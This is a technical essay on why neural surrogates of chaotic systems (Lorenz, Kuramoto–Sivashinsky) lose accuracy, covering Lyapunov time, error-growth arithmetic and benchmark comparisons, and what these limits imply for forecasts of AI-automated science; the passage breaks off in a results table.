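# Limits of learned surrogates for chaotic systems and what they imply for forecasts of AI-automated science

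## Chaos, Lyapunov time and learned surrogates

A learned surrogate, or emulator, is a model, usually a neural network, trained on examples of how a system changed in the past to predict how it will change next. Scientists use surrogates in place of simulations that solve the equations of physics step by step, mainly because a trained network can run much faster. Many of the systems they most want to simulate faster, such as the atmosphere, turbulent fluids and flames, are chaotic. Two nearly identical states of a chaotic system drift apart exponentially, so a tiny error in a forecast soon becomes large. Chaos limits how far ahead any method can forecast, and surrogates often become inaccurate well before that limit.

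Some people argue that if neural networks struggle to predict a stirred fluid, then forecasts that AI will soon automate science and speed up AI research look doubtful. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues mathematically that, because of chaos, exponential growth in a machine's knowledge may produce only linear growth in how far ahead it can predict, so even a superintelligence might plan only slightly better than a person. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) is more cautious, but also holds that chaos sets a low limit on how good any intelligence can get at some skills, and that this is relevant to how quickly AI could pull ahead of humans.

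Many working scientists have tried narrow machine-learning tools in their own fields, and the experience has made some of them doubt the wider claims about AI. In *The new AI for science is different*, the climate scientist DeWitt argues that this doubt confuses two uses of AI. A surrogate learns from many solved examples to guess the solution to a differential equation. A language model can instead write an algorithm that solves the equation, and people can read and check that algorithm. How much the failures of surrogates count against automated science therefore depends on what causes them, and simple arithmetic explains a good part of those failures.

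### Chaos and its unit of time

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. The state is the list of numbers that the rule needs in order to continue: three numbers for the Lorenz equations, the standard small example of chaos, and many millions for a weather model. Take two copies of a chaotic system whose states differ by a very small gap δ(0). On average the gap grows as

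δ(t) ≈ δ(0) exp(λt)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states separate. Strictly, λ is the limit of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)) for an infinitely small gap over an infinitely long time. A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as its state has numbers, since it stretches gaps in some directions and shrinks them in others, but the largest soon dominates.

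*Position*, a paper on forecasting time series (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), gives the usual definition of chaos, which requires both a positive Lyapunov exponent and bounded motion. A positive exponent is not enough by itself, since compound interest also magnifies small differences exponentially and is easy to forecast. Because a chaotic system keeps stretching small gaps while staying bounded, its motion folds back on itself and never exactly repeats.

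All this happens on the attractor, the set of states that a system keeps visiting after its starting state no longer matters. For a pendulum with friction, the attractor is a single point, the state in which the pendulum hangs still. For an oscillator with a steady beat, it is a closed loop. Chaotic systems have attractors with more intricate, fractal shapes, such as the Lorenz attractor, which looks like a pair of butterfly wings.

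The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The error doubles in about 0.7 of that time. Lyapunov times vary enormously between systems. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, puts the leading exponents of atmospheric models at 0.2 to 0.4 per day, which makes the Lyapunov time two and a half to five days. In a rotating detonation engine, which burns fuel in a travelling shock wave, the chemistry sets it at 10 to 100 billionths of a second. For convection in the Earth's mantle, AI Impacts thinks it is unlikely to be under 100,000 years. A ten-day forecast is therefore difficult for the atmosphere but trivial for the mantle, so researchers quote forecast horizons in Lyapunov times to make them comparable.

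### The horizon of a perfect model

Suppose a forecaster has the exact equations and a computer that never rounds, and lacks only an exact measurement of the present. The starting error e₀ grows to e₀ exp(λt). If the forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance, the horizon T satisfies e₀ exp(λT) = tolerance, and so

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / e₀)

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurement. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely adds ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times, and the next tenfold improvement adds only the same amount.

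*Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives the example of squaring a number, subtracting 1.9, and repeating once a second. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is off by one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres), the forecast holds for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times finer extends that to 74 seconds. With an error of one Planck length, some 25 orders of magnitude smaller than an ångström, the forecast holds only 3.14 times as long as the original. The formula fits these numbers well. The six tenfold improvements that extended the forecast from 49 to 74 seconds added about 4.2 seconds each, which implies an exponent near 0.55 per second. At that rate, 25 tenfold improvements give almost exactly the factor of 3.14.

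Real systems depart from the formula in three ways. First, errors grow exponentially only while they are small, because the size of the attractor limits how far apart two states can get. Second, the exponent is an average, and some parts of an attractor stretch errors much faster than others. *Data-Driven Performance Measures using Global Properties of Attractors for Black-Box Surrogate Models* (2025) warns that the forecast horizon therefore depends strongly on the starting point, so a single impressive forecast proves little about a surrogate. Third, in systems with many interacting scales, such as the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so better measurement extends the horizon even less than the formula's logarithm implies.

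### The horizon of a surrogate

A surrogate usually learns one short step. Given the state now, it predicts the state a time Δt later, and to forecast further the user feeds it its own output again and again. This is a rollout. Two things happen to the error at every step of it. Chaos multiplies whatever error is already there by L = exp(λΔt), and the surrogate adds a fresh error of at most ε. After one step the error is at most Le₀ + ε, after two steps L²e₀ + ε(1 + L), and after n steps

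eₙ ≤ Lⁿe₀ + ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The sum in brackets equals (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). Now give the surrogate a perfect start, e₀ = 0, and ask when the right-hand side reaches the tolerance. Since n steps last T = nΔt, Lⁿ is exp(λT), and rearranging gives

λT = ln(1 + tolerance × (L − 1)/ε)

The left-hand side is the horizon in Lyapunov times. In *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, Gross (2026) derives a nearly identical result for a family of simple forecasting models and describes it as established theory. The formula gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, because L here measures average stretching and a guarantee would need the worst-case stretching.

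Each step is 0.02 Lyapunov times long, so L is about 1.0202. Errors are in units of the system's standard deviation, the typical distance of its state from the average.

| One-step error ε | Horizon in Lyapunov times, tolerance 0.1 | Horizon in Lyapunov times, tolerance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 | 11.3 |

Even with an error of a tenth of a percent per step, a surrogate's forecast stays within the stricter tolerance for barely one Lyapunov time, because that time holds fifty steps and each adds its own error. Over a long rollout, these errors have the same effect as a single starting error of ε/(L − 1), here about fifty times the per-step error ε.

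Cutting the error from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ extends the forecast by 4.6 Lyapunov times, or 2.3 for each tenfold improvement. A perfect model gains the same amount from a tenfold improvement in measurement. The gain is also the same whether a graduate student, a large laboratory or an AI system makes the improvement. This supports the sceptics to a point, because ingenuity cannot change the logarithmic relation between error and forecast length. But the formula does not determine how quickly tenfold improvements arrive or how much they cost, and automated research would change both.

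### Four causes of failure

A forecast of a chaotic system can fail because of an uncertain starting state, error in the model, limited numerical precision, or instability that the surrogate itself adds. People often blame all of these on "chaos", which hides that some are far easier to fix than others.

Error in the starting state, e₀ in the formulas, limits forecasts from the exact equations as much as those from any surrogate. A surrogate has reached this limit when its forecasts are as accurate as those of a conventional solver with the true equations and the same imprecise start. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, found this for a polynomial model trained on data of reduced precision. Further training cannot lengthen the forecast of such a surrogate; only a better estimate of the starting state can.

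Model error, ε, can come from too little data, from unrecorded variables, or from a network that cannot represent the true rule. Neural networks also tend to learn smooth, large-scale structure long before fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias. More data and better design can reduce most of this error. They cannot remove random disturbances of the system itself, which enter at every step just as ε does and remain even when the forecaster knows the equations exactly. Durstewitz and colleagues ran the Lorenz equations several times from an identical start with random noise added. With 1% noise the runs soon diverged, and with 10% the team judged prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless. They advise great care with any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system for longer than that.

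Computers round numbers, and chaos magnifies rounding errors like any others. In the blog post *How chaotic is chaos?*, the software developer Rackauckas solved the Lorenz equations at increasingly strict accuracy to see how long the solution could be trusted. Ordinary 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 digits, kept the trajectory accurate until about time 35. Reaching time 60 required an accuracy of about 10⁻³² per step, the limit of 128-bit arithmetic. The system's Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906, so time 35 is about 32 Lyapunov times, close to the 34 that the perfect-model formula gives for a starting error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and a tolerance of 0.1.

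Most neural networks use numbers of 32 bits or fewer. Rounding error at 32 bits is around 10⁻⁷, the last row of the table, so such a network cannot be expected to stay accurate for much more than ten Lyapunov times in a rollout of that kind, however well it has learned the system. Rackauckas makes the stronger claim that no 32-bit model will ever forecast a chaotic system accurately. This is right for the usual Lorenz picture, which covers a hundred time units, or about 90 Lyapunov times. It is too strong in general, because a forecast of five or even ten Lyapunov times is still a real forecast, and 32-bit precision is enough for that.

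The instability that a surrogate adds is easier to miss, because the one-step error may be small. The network is trained on true states, but during a rollout its inputs are its own slightly wrong predictions, and its errors on these can be larger. Gross gives an extreme example, a purely linear model that predicts the next state of a chaotic system from its last 150 states. Its training error was about 10⁻⁷, which by the formula should give a horizon of around ten Lyapunov times, but its actual horizon was close to zero. The model had learned to extend smooth curves, which works very well for one step, but it had learned nothing of the nonlinear rule that produces them.

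Mathematically, a mismatch of this kind can raise the multiplier L above the value chaos alone would give it. Duraisamy measured the effect with networks trained on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of spatially extended chaos. In every architecture and training set-up tested, forecast errors grew faster than the Lyapunov rate, typically by a factor of a few. If errors grow at three times the Lyapunov rate, the surrogate in the table with a one-step error of 10⁻⁵ has a horizon of 2.1 Lyapunov times instead of 5.3, and each further tenfold reduction in one-step error adds less than 0.8 Lyapunov times. This loss is not due to chaos, so a better surrogate could recover it, as could a hybrid that periodically returns to a conventional solver before the errors build up.

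### Why the threshold matters

Researchers usually report the horizon as a valid prediction time, measured in Lyapunov times. This is the time until the forecast's error first passes a chosen threshold, where the error is the distance between forecast and truth divided by the system's standard deviation. There is no agreed threshold. Schötz and Boers use 0.5, *Watch your neighbors* (2026) uses 0.3, and Gross typically uses 1. *Data-Driven Performance Measures using Global Properties of Attractors for Black-Box Surrogate Models* uses 0.4 for the squared error, which is equivalent to about 0.63 for the error itself.

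The choice of error threshold changes the measured horizon even when the forecast stays the same. While errors grow at the Lyapunov rate, raising the threshold from ε₁ to ε₂ adds ln(ε₂/ε₁) Lyapunov times, a conversion that Schötz and Boers found rough but usable for models that perform well. Raising it from 0.3 to one standard deviation adds 1.2 Lyapunov times, which hardly matters for a surrogate that manages ten but can be most of the result for a weak one. In the table, relaxing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.4 doubles the horizon of the worst surrogate and lengthens that of the best by only a seventh.

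A natural upper limit for the error threshold is one standard deviation, the typical error from always predicting the long-run average. With that threshold, a forecast counts as valid until it is no more accurate than a prediction that ignores the system's current state.

Differences of one or two Lyapunov times between papers often come from how the horizon is calculated. For the Halvorsen system, a common test case, published values of the largest exponent range from 0.72 to 0.81, which alone changes a horizon expressed in Lyapunov times by about 12%. *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2026) measures the horizon as the time until the accumulated squared error passes a threshold. It does not compare the horizons of its two test systems because their thresholds differ.

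### Trajectories and long-run statistics

Forecasting the exact trajectory is infeasible for some systems. Duraisamy estimates that one working run of the detonation engine lasts 10,000 to 100,000 Lyapunov times. Even with perfect equations, forecasting 10,000 Lyapunov times ahead would require measuring the starting state accurately to more than 4,000 decimal places. Engineers would settle for long-run statistics (averages, spectra and frequencies over the attractor), such as the average pressure or how often the flame goes out. These can be right even when the forecast of the trajectory is wrong.

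A computed Lorenz trajectory is eventually wrong in every digit, yet it still traces the correct butterfly-shaped attractor. Rackauckas explains this with the shadowing lemma, a theorem by which a trajectory with small numerical errors stays close to some true trajectory that began from a slightly different state. The computed trajectory therefore has much the same long-run averages as the true one. The Lorenz equations do not meet the technical condition of the standard theorem, but they too have well-defined long-run averages. The argument does not automatically extend to surrogates, because it covers only small errors in solving the right equations. A network that has learned a somewhat different rule may have a different attractor.

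Forecasting skill and correct statistics need separate tests, because a model can have either without the other. Duraisamy complains that papers on surrogates often present matching averages and energy spectra as if they were predictions. A model can match these without predicting which part of the attractor the system will visit next. Durstewitz and colleagues found the opposite failure when they ran a range of forecasting models for 10,000 steps on real data, including electricity, weather and brain recordings. Several general-purpose forecasters that did respectably over short horizons ended up on a flat line or blew up, and some large pre-trained ones began repeating a stretch of their own input. Models trained specifically to reproduce a system's dynamics kept realistic behaviour going much longer, and on some of the datasets they also gave better short-term forecasts. Durstewitz and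 colleagues build models of this second kind themselves, so their ranking deserves some caution, although the finding that some general-purpose forecasters went flat does not depend on it.

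## The Lorenz equations and other small chaotic systems

Most new methods for forecasting chaos get their first test on the Lorenz equations, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x measures how fast the fluid turns over, while y and z describe how its temperature varies. With the usual settings, σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the state circles one wing of the butterfly a few times, crosses to the other wing, and keeps switching without settling into a pattern. The Lyapunov time is about 1.1 time units.

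Small systems like the Lorenz equations are about the easiest chaotic systems for a surrogate to learn, and a laptop can generate any amount of clean training data for them. This makes it easier to identify what limits a forecast than in a turbulent fluid.

### How long a computer can follow the true path

Scoring a forecast requires a correct answer to compare it with, which is hard to compute for a chaotic system. To find his limits for 64-bit and 128-bit numbers in *How chaotic is chaos?*, Rackauckas solved the Lorenz equations 100 times from the same start at each level of accuracy. At every step he added a random error about as large as the solver's estimate of its inaccuracy. The solution is trustworthy until the runs separate and some land on the wrong wing of the attractor.

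| Calculation | Correct until about | In Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|
| Default solver settings | t = 20 | 18 |
| Best possible with 64-bit numbers | t = 35 | 32 |
| Errors near 10⁻³² per step, 128-bit numbers | t = 60 | 54 |

The last of these took about eight minutes with specialised software. Rackauckas estimated that it would have taken more than two days without it.

He also writes that any claim of accurate forecasts is "pretty dubious beyond a Lyapunov time", but his own runs followed the right path for 18 Lyapunov times, even with the fairly loose default settings. An error grows by a factor of only 2.7 in one Lyapunov time, and whether that ruins a forecast depends on how small the error was at the start. Khovanov (2026), in *What is non-hyperbolicity, that we should be mindful of it?*, ran a similar test with simpler solvers, starting 1,000 slightly different but equally valid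 versions of a standard method from one state of the Lorenz system. Their solutions looked identical until about t = 12.7, or 11.5 Lyapunov times.

Rackauckas also complains that tests in machine-learning papers end before the chaos begins. In one of his examples, researchers trained a network on the Lorenz equations up to t = 10 and forecast to t = 15, which he calls a test on a non-chaotic system. But errors grow from the first step, even though they only become visible in his plots at t = 20. Five time units are 4.5 Lyapunov times, over which an average error grows about ninetyfold, so this is a test of chaos, though a short one. His objection to very long forecasts is stronger. To check a forecast 50 Lyapunov times ahead, researchers need a reference path computed with more than 64-bit precision, and he saw no sign of one in the papers he looked at.

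### Gilpin's benchmark

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives two or three Lyapunov times as the conventional limit of meaningful prediction. This limit could come from measurement error. In the perfect-model formula, with a tolerance of 0.4 standard deviations, a horizon of two to three Lyapunov times corresponds to a starting error of 2% to 5%, which is plausible for a real measurement. Surrogates have predicted much further ahead on simulated data, which have no such error.

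*Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) was the largest comparison of its time. It tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 small chaotic systems from fields including climate science and neuroscience, and scored them with 17 measures of error. Each method learned one system at a time from a record of ten typical cycles, then continued a record in a rollout.

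The best forecast followed the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard test case, for about 22 Lyapunov times. Across all 135 systems, forecasts from the best methods lasted an average of 14 Lyapunov times. These methods were large general-purpose networks, such as transformers and NBEATS, with no built-in assumptions about physics. According to Gilpin, forecasts typically lasted about 5 Lyapunov times before large machine-learning models, and the target in a well-known 1991 forecasting competition was about 1.

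These horizons are longer than the ten or so Lyapunov times expected from a network with 32-bit numbers, partly because the scoring is lenient. Gilpin used a percentage error that runs from 0 to 200 and averaged it over the whole forecast so far. In one version of the calculation, a forecast counted as valid while this running average stayed below 50. Two unrelated paths typically score around 140, so a forecast that was perfect for nine Lyapunov times and no better than an unrelated path for the next five would still count as valid at fourteen. There has been real progress since 1991, but these horizons are not directly comparable with those that end when the error first crosses a threshold.

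When Gilpin shortened the training records, methods with some physics built in did relatively better. One of them fits the next state as a combination of products of past values. Most of the 135 systems contain such products, so this method can come close to learning the true rule from few examples. It and the related reservoir computers also needed about a hundredth of the training time. With more data, their errors levelled off and the large networks overtook them, while NBEATS did well with both short and long records.

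Gilpin also found that the Lyapunov exponent only weakly predicted which systems the best models could forecast, and that the connection disappeared over long horizons. He suggests that either the models were not yet good enough for chaos to limit them, or other properties of a system also matter. The surrogate formula makes the first explanation plausible. A horizon in Lyapunov times depends mainly on the one-step error, which depends on how hard the system is to learn, and that may have little to do with how chaotic it is. If the first explanation is right, most of these forecasts failed because of model error that better methods could still reduce.

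### Forecasting a new system from a short record

Gilpin trained each method on the system it would forecast. A pretrained forecaster is instead trained once on a large collection of time series. A user then gives it a short record of a system that was not in its training data, and it continues the record without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

An early test of pretrained forecasters on chaotic systems used Chronos, which processes a series of numbers much as a language model processes a series of words. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) summarize this earlier study of theirs in *Context Parroting*, reporting that pretrained forecasters, though not designed for chaos, did better than conventional networks trained on the system itself when data were scarce.

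Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) built *Panda* specifically to forecast small chaotic systems. They started from 129 known chaotic systems and created new ones by randomly changing the parameters of two systems and letting one drive the other. After discarding every new system that settled down, grew without bound or repeated itself, they had about 20,000 chaotic ones. They trained Panda, a transformer with 21 million parameters, only on simulations of these. It processes a time series in blocks of 16 points and, unlike most pretrained forecasters, processes all the variables together, which matters because each variable in a chaotic system drives the others.

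To test Panda, Lai and colleagues held out 20 of the original systems and all their descendants, about 9,300 systems in total. Panda had lower errors on these than Chronos and several other pretrained models, some up to ten times larger. It also had lower errors than a version of Chronos trained further on the same chaotic data, both on the held-out systems and on recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits.

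Panda's forecasts of unfamiliar systems improved as the number of different systems in its training data increased. Lai and colleagues trained on eight datasets of equal size, ranging from a single path through each of 20,000 systems to 128 paths through each of about 156. The improvement suggests that Panda learned something about chaotic systems in general and did not just memorise particular attractors.

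Long forecasts were weaker. Panda eventually drifts towards the average and stays there. On a measure of how far the forecast strays from the true attractor, Panda scored 3.9 after 512 points and its best rival 4.7. By 3,072 points the retrained Chronos had moved slightly ahead. Lai and colleagues give horizons in data points, so these results do not convert directly into Lyapunov times. Rackauckas objects that in one of their example forecasts the path changes wings only once, which is a fair warning that a model that can forecast chaos may not do so for long.

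DynaMix, developed by Durstewitz and colleagues, is a much smaller recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step. They report that it has 0.01% as many parameters as Chronos and was trained on only 34 systems. In their tests it was the only pretrained model that reproduced the long-run behaviour of chaotic systems, and it often gave better short-term forecasts than its competitors, which included Panda. Lai and colleagues found that Panda, their own model, gave better short-term forecasts than DynaMix. They agree that DynaMix preserves the shape of an attractor better, and say that it was not designed for their set-up. Each team's own model did better in its own tests, so the short-term ranking remains open.

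### Copying the past

Zhang and Gilpin had noticed that Chronos often forecasts chaos in a very simple way. It looks for an earlier stretch of the record that resembles the most recent one, and copies what came next. They turned this into an algorithm of a few lines, which they call context parroting:

1. Take the last few points of the record, for example five.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of the same length and find the closest match.
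3. Copy the points that followed the match, and use them as the forecast.

They tested parroting on the 135 systems of Gilpin's collection, with 20 starting points for each. Every method received 512 points, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 10 Lyapunov times. Parroting beat Chronos, DynaMix and four other pretrained models on both forecast error and the shape of the attractor, with about a millionth of Chronos's computation. On four harder datasets, including a turbulent wake and heart recordings, it was the only method that always ranked in the top three, although two of the pretrained models had smaller errors on the wake. The main comparison did not include Panda.

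Copying works because a system on its attractor keeps returning close to states it has been in before. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance to the closest match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the number of points in the record and d is the dimension of the attractor. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2, so a match ten times closer requires a record a hundred times longer, and it extends the forecast by the usual 2.3 Lyapunov times. On an attractor of dimension 10, the same gain would require a record ten billion times longer, so copying is practical only for small systems.

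A model that had learned the equations would not face this limit. The polynomial model of Schötz and Boers, for example, forecast as well as a conventional solver with the true equations. Zhang and Gilpin say that a pretrained forecaster that cannot beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. For the models they tested, this seems right when the record is long. On short records Chronos did better than parroting, so it must also do something else, perhaps continue the local trend. Zhang and Gilpin found that, with a long enough record, parroting matched the frequencies in the true signal better than Chronos or DynaMix did, even though a copied forecast eventually repeats itself and a chaotic system does not.

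Replay can also come from the way a network is trained. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (Lim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the function that best fits a finite record under flow matching, a common method for training generative models. This function is a weighted average of the steps in the record, with the most weight on steps that began near the current state, plus a correction for the noise that the method adds. A network that met its training objective perfectly would therefore be blending pieces of its training data, so a network could do something more general only by not fitting the data exactly.

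### Collapse and language models

Researchers can learn more about a surrogate by changing the conditions, because copying cannot work when the future is unlike anything in the record. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, did this with a model of a food chain in which a predator eats a consumer that eats a plant-like resource. The parameter K sets how much of the resource the environment can support. The three populations fluctuate chaotically forever when K is below 0.99976, but above that value they fluctuate only for a while before the predator dies out.

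Zhai and colleagues trained transformers and reservoir computers at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with the value of K as an input. Both learned to forecast the healthy food chain several Lyapunov times ahead. They then raised K step by step to find the value at which each network first forecast a collapse, and repeated this with 50 trained networks of each kind.

| | Reservoir computer | Transformer |
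|---|---|---|
| Runs that forecast a collapse | 100% | 38% |
| Value of K at which it came (true value 0.99976) | 0.99986 | 1.15 |
| Training time | under 1 second | about 96 minutes |

The transformers that did forecast a collapse put it about 16 times too far beyond the last training value. In models of a power grid and a laser, transformers almost never forecast the collapse. Zhai and colleagues think this is because a reservoir computer is itself a dynamical system, whose behaviour shifts smoothly as K changes, while a transformer learns to continue familiar patterns. This explanation is plausible but untested, and three values of K are very few to learn from. It remains open whether larger transformers with more varied training would succeed. The experiment does show that a good forecast under familiar conditions is weak evidence that a network has learned the system's underlying rule.

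In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Yao and Jiang (2026) built a forecaster around the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, adding components designed for chaotic systems. The forecaster received only 30 points for each forecast, about one Lyapunov time, but this was not a zero-shot test because it had trained on 30,000 points from the same equations. Its forecasts of the Lorenz equations stayed valid for 4.6 Lyapunov times. Under the same conditions, forecasts from NBEATS stayed valid for 1.2 Lyapunov times, and those from Panda, which needs a longer record, for close to zero.

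The language model contributed little to this. When Yao and Jiang replaced it with an ordinary transformer that worked directly on the numbers, the horizon was still 4.1 Lyapunov times. On the Rössler equations, another small system, both versions reached 9.5, but the test stopped at 10, so the comparison is not very informative. Much larger language models did no better than GPT-2. These results are unsurprising, because the language model here only transforms numbers inside a surrogate, whereas DeWitt has in mind a model that reasons about the equations or writes a program to solve them.

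### What noise does to the horizon

Every horizon above ten Lyapunov times in this section comes from simulated data without noise. If the state of a real Lorenz system is measured with an error of 1% of a standard deviation, even a perfect model has a horizon of only ln(0.4/0.01), or 3.7 Lyapunov times, at a tolerance of 0.4. That is about four time units. A surrogate's one-step errors add to the measurement error. The table uses steps of 0.02 Lyapunov times, as the earlier one does.

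| One-step error of the surrogate | Horizon with a perfect start | Horizon with 1% measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 11.3 | 3.7 |

With 1% measurement error, reducing the surrogate's error from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ extends the forecast by less than 0.1 Lyapunov times, compared with 4.6 on clean data. A surrogate can therefore score much better on a clean-data benchmark while barely improving forecasts from noisy measurements. More accurate measurements would improve those forecasts far more, as would combining many past measurements so that their errors partly cancel.

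When Yao and Jiang added noise to the inputs of their forecaster, noise of up to about 1% made little difference, but more than that made the forecasts clearly worse. The same arithmetic probably explains this. A forecaster that lasts four or five Lyapunov times already makes errors equivalent to a starting error of around 1%, so smaller disturbances add little.

Noise in the system itself is worse, because even a perfect measurement of the starting state would not remove it. Khovanov started 1,000 runs of the Lorenz equations from the same state and added very weak random disturbances during each run. The runs spread apart about six time units earlier than the solutions from his 1,000 noise-free solvers, which leaves a prediction horizon of roughly six Lyapunov times. Durstewitz and colleagues' warning about forecasting noisy systems beyond a single Lyapunov time looks too strict for noise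 this weak, though not for the much stronger noise in their own runs.

Researchers normally train a surrogate on a single computed path and measure how long its forecast follows another. Khovanov instead compared a reservoir computer's forecast with 1,000 noisy runs from the same start. The forecast horizon varied widely across the runs, and the horizon measured against the noise-free path was longer than the average. He recommends reporting the whole range, along with the time at which the noisy runs separate from each other, since no forecast can be expected to last longer than that. His evidence so far covers two chaotic systems and one type of network.

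## The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation

Unlike the Lorenz system, flames, fluids and the atmosphere vary from place to place, and many parts of them can be unstable at once. Researchers usually first test surrogates for this kind of chaos on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

Yoshiki Kuramoto and Gregory Sivashinsky derived the equation independently in the 1970s, Kuramoto while studying chemical reactions and Sivashinsky while studying flames. For a flame front, u is the slope of the front at position x and time t. The second-derivative term makes ripples grow, the fourth-derivative term damps the finest ones, and the term u ∂u/∂x passes energy from the growing ripples to the damped ones. A small ripple with wavenumber k (2π divided by its wavelength) grows at a rate of k² − k⁴. Ripples shorter than about 6.3 units therefore die out, while longer ones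 grow, fastest at about 9 units. The ripples combine into a row of humps that keep drifting, merging and splitting.

The equation's only parameter is the length L of the domain, whose ends usually join to form a loop. A longer domain contains more chaos, but errors in it grow no faster. *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data* (Pathak, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) reports that the largest Lyapunov exponent stayed between 0.09 and 0.1 as L rose from 100 to 1,600, while the dimension of the attractor rose from 23 to 338. Researchers can therefore make the system larger while keeping the Lyapunov time at ten or eleven time units. Forecasting by finding a similar past state and copying what followed works well for small systems but is impractical here. At L = 200 the attractor has a dimension of 43, so finding a match ten times closer would take a record about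 10⁴³ times longer.

### Reservoir computing

Many of the best-known forecasts of this equation come from reservoir computing, which trains only the last layer of a network. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, used it as follows:

1. Build a "reservoir", a network of several thousand nodes with random connections, and never change those connections.
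2. Feed in the recorded states of the system one after another. The node values r change according to r(t + Δt) = tanh(A r(t) + W u(t)), where u is the input, A and W are fixed random matrices, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the node values, and of some of their squares, that best reproduces the next recorded state. This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights, so a computer can solve it directly.
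4. To forecast, connect the output to the input, so that the reservoir runs on its own predictions.

The influence of earlier inputs on the node values fades over time, so to forecast from a new starting point, the user only has to feed in a short stretch of recent measurements, without retraining.

The 2017 test used a reservoir of 9,000 nodes, a domain of L = 60 and a training record of about 1,600 Lyapunov times. The forecast stayed accurate for about five Lyapunov times, judged by eye from one plotted run. Pathak and colleagues were more interested in long-run behaviour. After its forecast failed, the reservoir kept producing realistic patterns, and its positive Lyapunov exponents closely matched those of the equation. A reservoir with 5,000 nodes and stronger internal connections also forecast accurately at first, but its later patterns had the wrong mix of frequencies.

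### Dividing a large domain

A single reservoir needs more nodes as the domain grows, and training soon takes too much computation. The 2018 paper avoided this by splitting the domain among many reservoirs, which works because each point depends only on nearby points over one short step. Pathak and colleagues divided a domain of L = 200, with 512 grid points, among 64 reservoirs of 5,000 nodes each. Each reservoir predicted eight adjacent points from those eight and the six on each side. Neighbouring reservoirs exchanged predictions after every step, so a disturbance could still travel across the whole domain.

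Other researchers usually cite this paper for a forecast of about eight Lyapunov times. The paper bases that figure on a plot of the error and states no threshold. Forecasts lasted about as long in domains up to L = 1,600 when the number of reservoirs grew in proportion. A larger domain therefore did not in itself shorten the forecast, as long as the surrogate reflected the local nature of the equation.

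Pathak and colleagues also ran the exact equation from the reservoirs' first, slightly wrong output. That forecast lasted only slightly longer than the reservoirs' own, so the errors the reservoirs added later did little harm. By the surrogate formula, those errors would have shortened the forecast by nearly four Lyapunov times, because the formula treats one-step errors as all pushing in the same direction. In practice many of them probably cancel. The limit of eight Lyapunov times still depended on the surrogate as well as on chaos, because the starting error was the reservoirs' own and a more accurate surrogate would have started closer to the truth.

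In *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos*, Fleddermann, Parlitz and Wellecke (2025) measured the benefit of dividing the domain among several reservoirs. They used L = 60 and an error threshold of 0.5, and averaged 500 forecasts for each set-up. Forecasts from single reservoirs of up to 8,000 nodes lasted less than five Lyapunov times on average, in line with the 2017 result. Eight reservoirs extended the forecast a great deal, but adding more helped only slightly. The best overlap between neighbouring regions was roughly the distance over which values of u remain correlated.

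They then compressed each reservoir's input, keeping only the combinations of neighbouring values that vary most. The paper's forecast of about ten Lyapunov times used this compression with eight reservoirs of 8,000 nodes each, but it is a single example, not an average. For reservoirs that large, compression improved the average forecast only slightly. The main benefit was less computation, since groups of reservoirs with fewer than 500 nodes each could outperform a single reservoir of 8,000.

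### Nine years of longer forecasts

Two recent surrogates do not use a random reservoir. Shokar, Kerswell and Haynes (2025), in *Conditioning on PDE Parameters to Generalise Deep Learning Emulation*, trained a transformer in which each point takes information only from its neighbourhood. Its forecasts stayed close to the true solution for about seven Lyapunov times at L = 22, 56 and 144.

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (Huang, Kurths and Tang, 2026) replaces the random network with a fixed list of functions. The method computes sines and cosines of each value in the last few states, then fits a linear readout as before. It is named after Kolmogorov and Arnold, who proved that any continuous function of many variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition.

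| Source | Domain size L | Horizon in Lyapunov times | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, 2017 | 60 | about 5 | by eye, one run |
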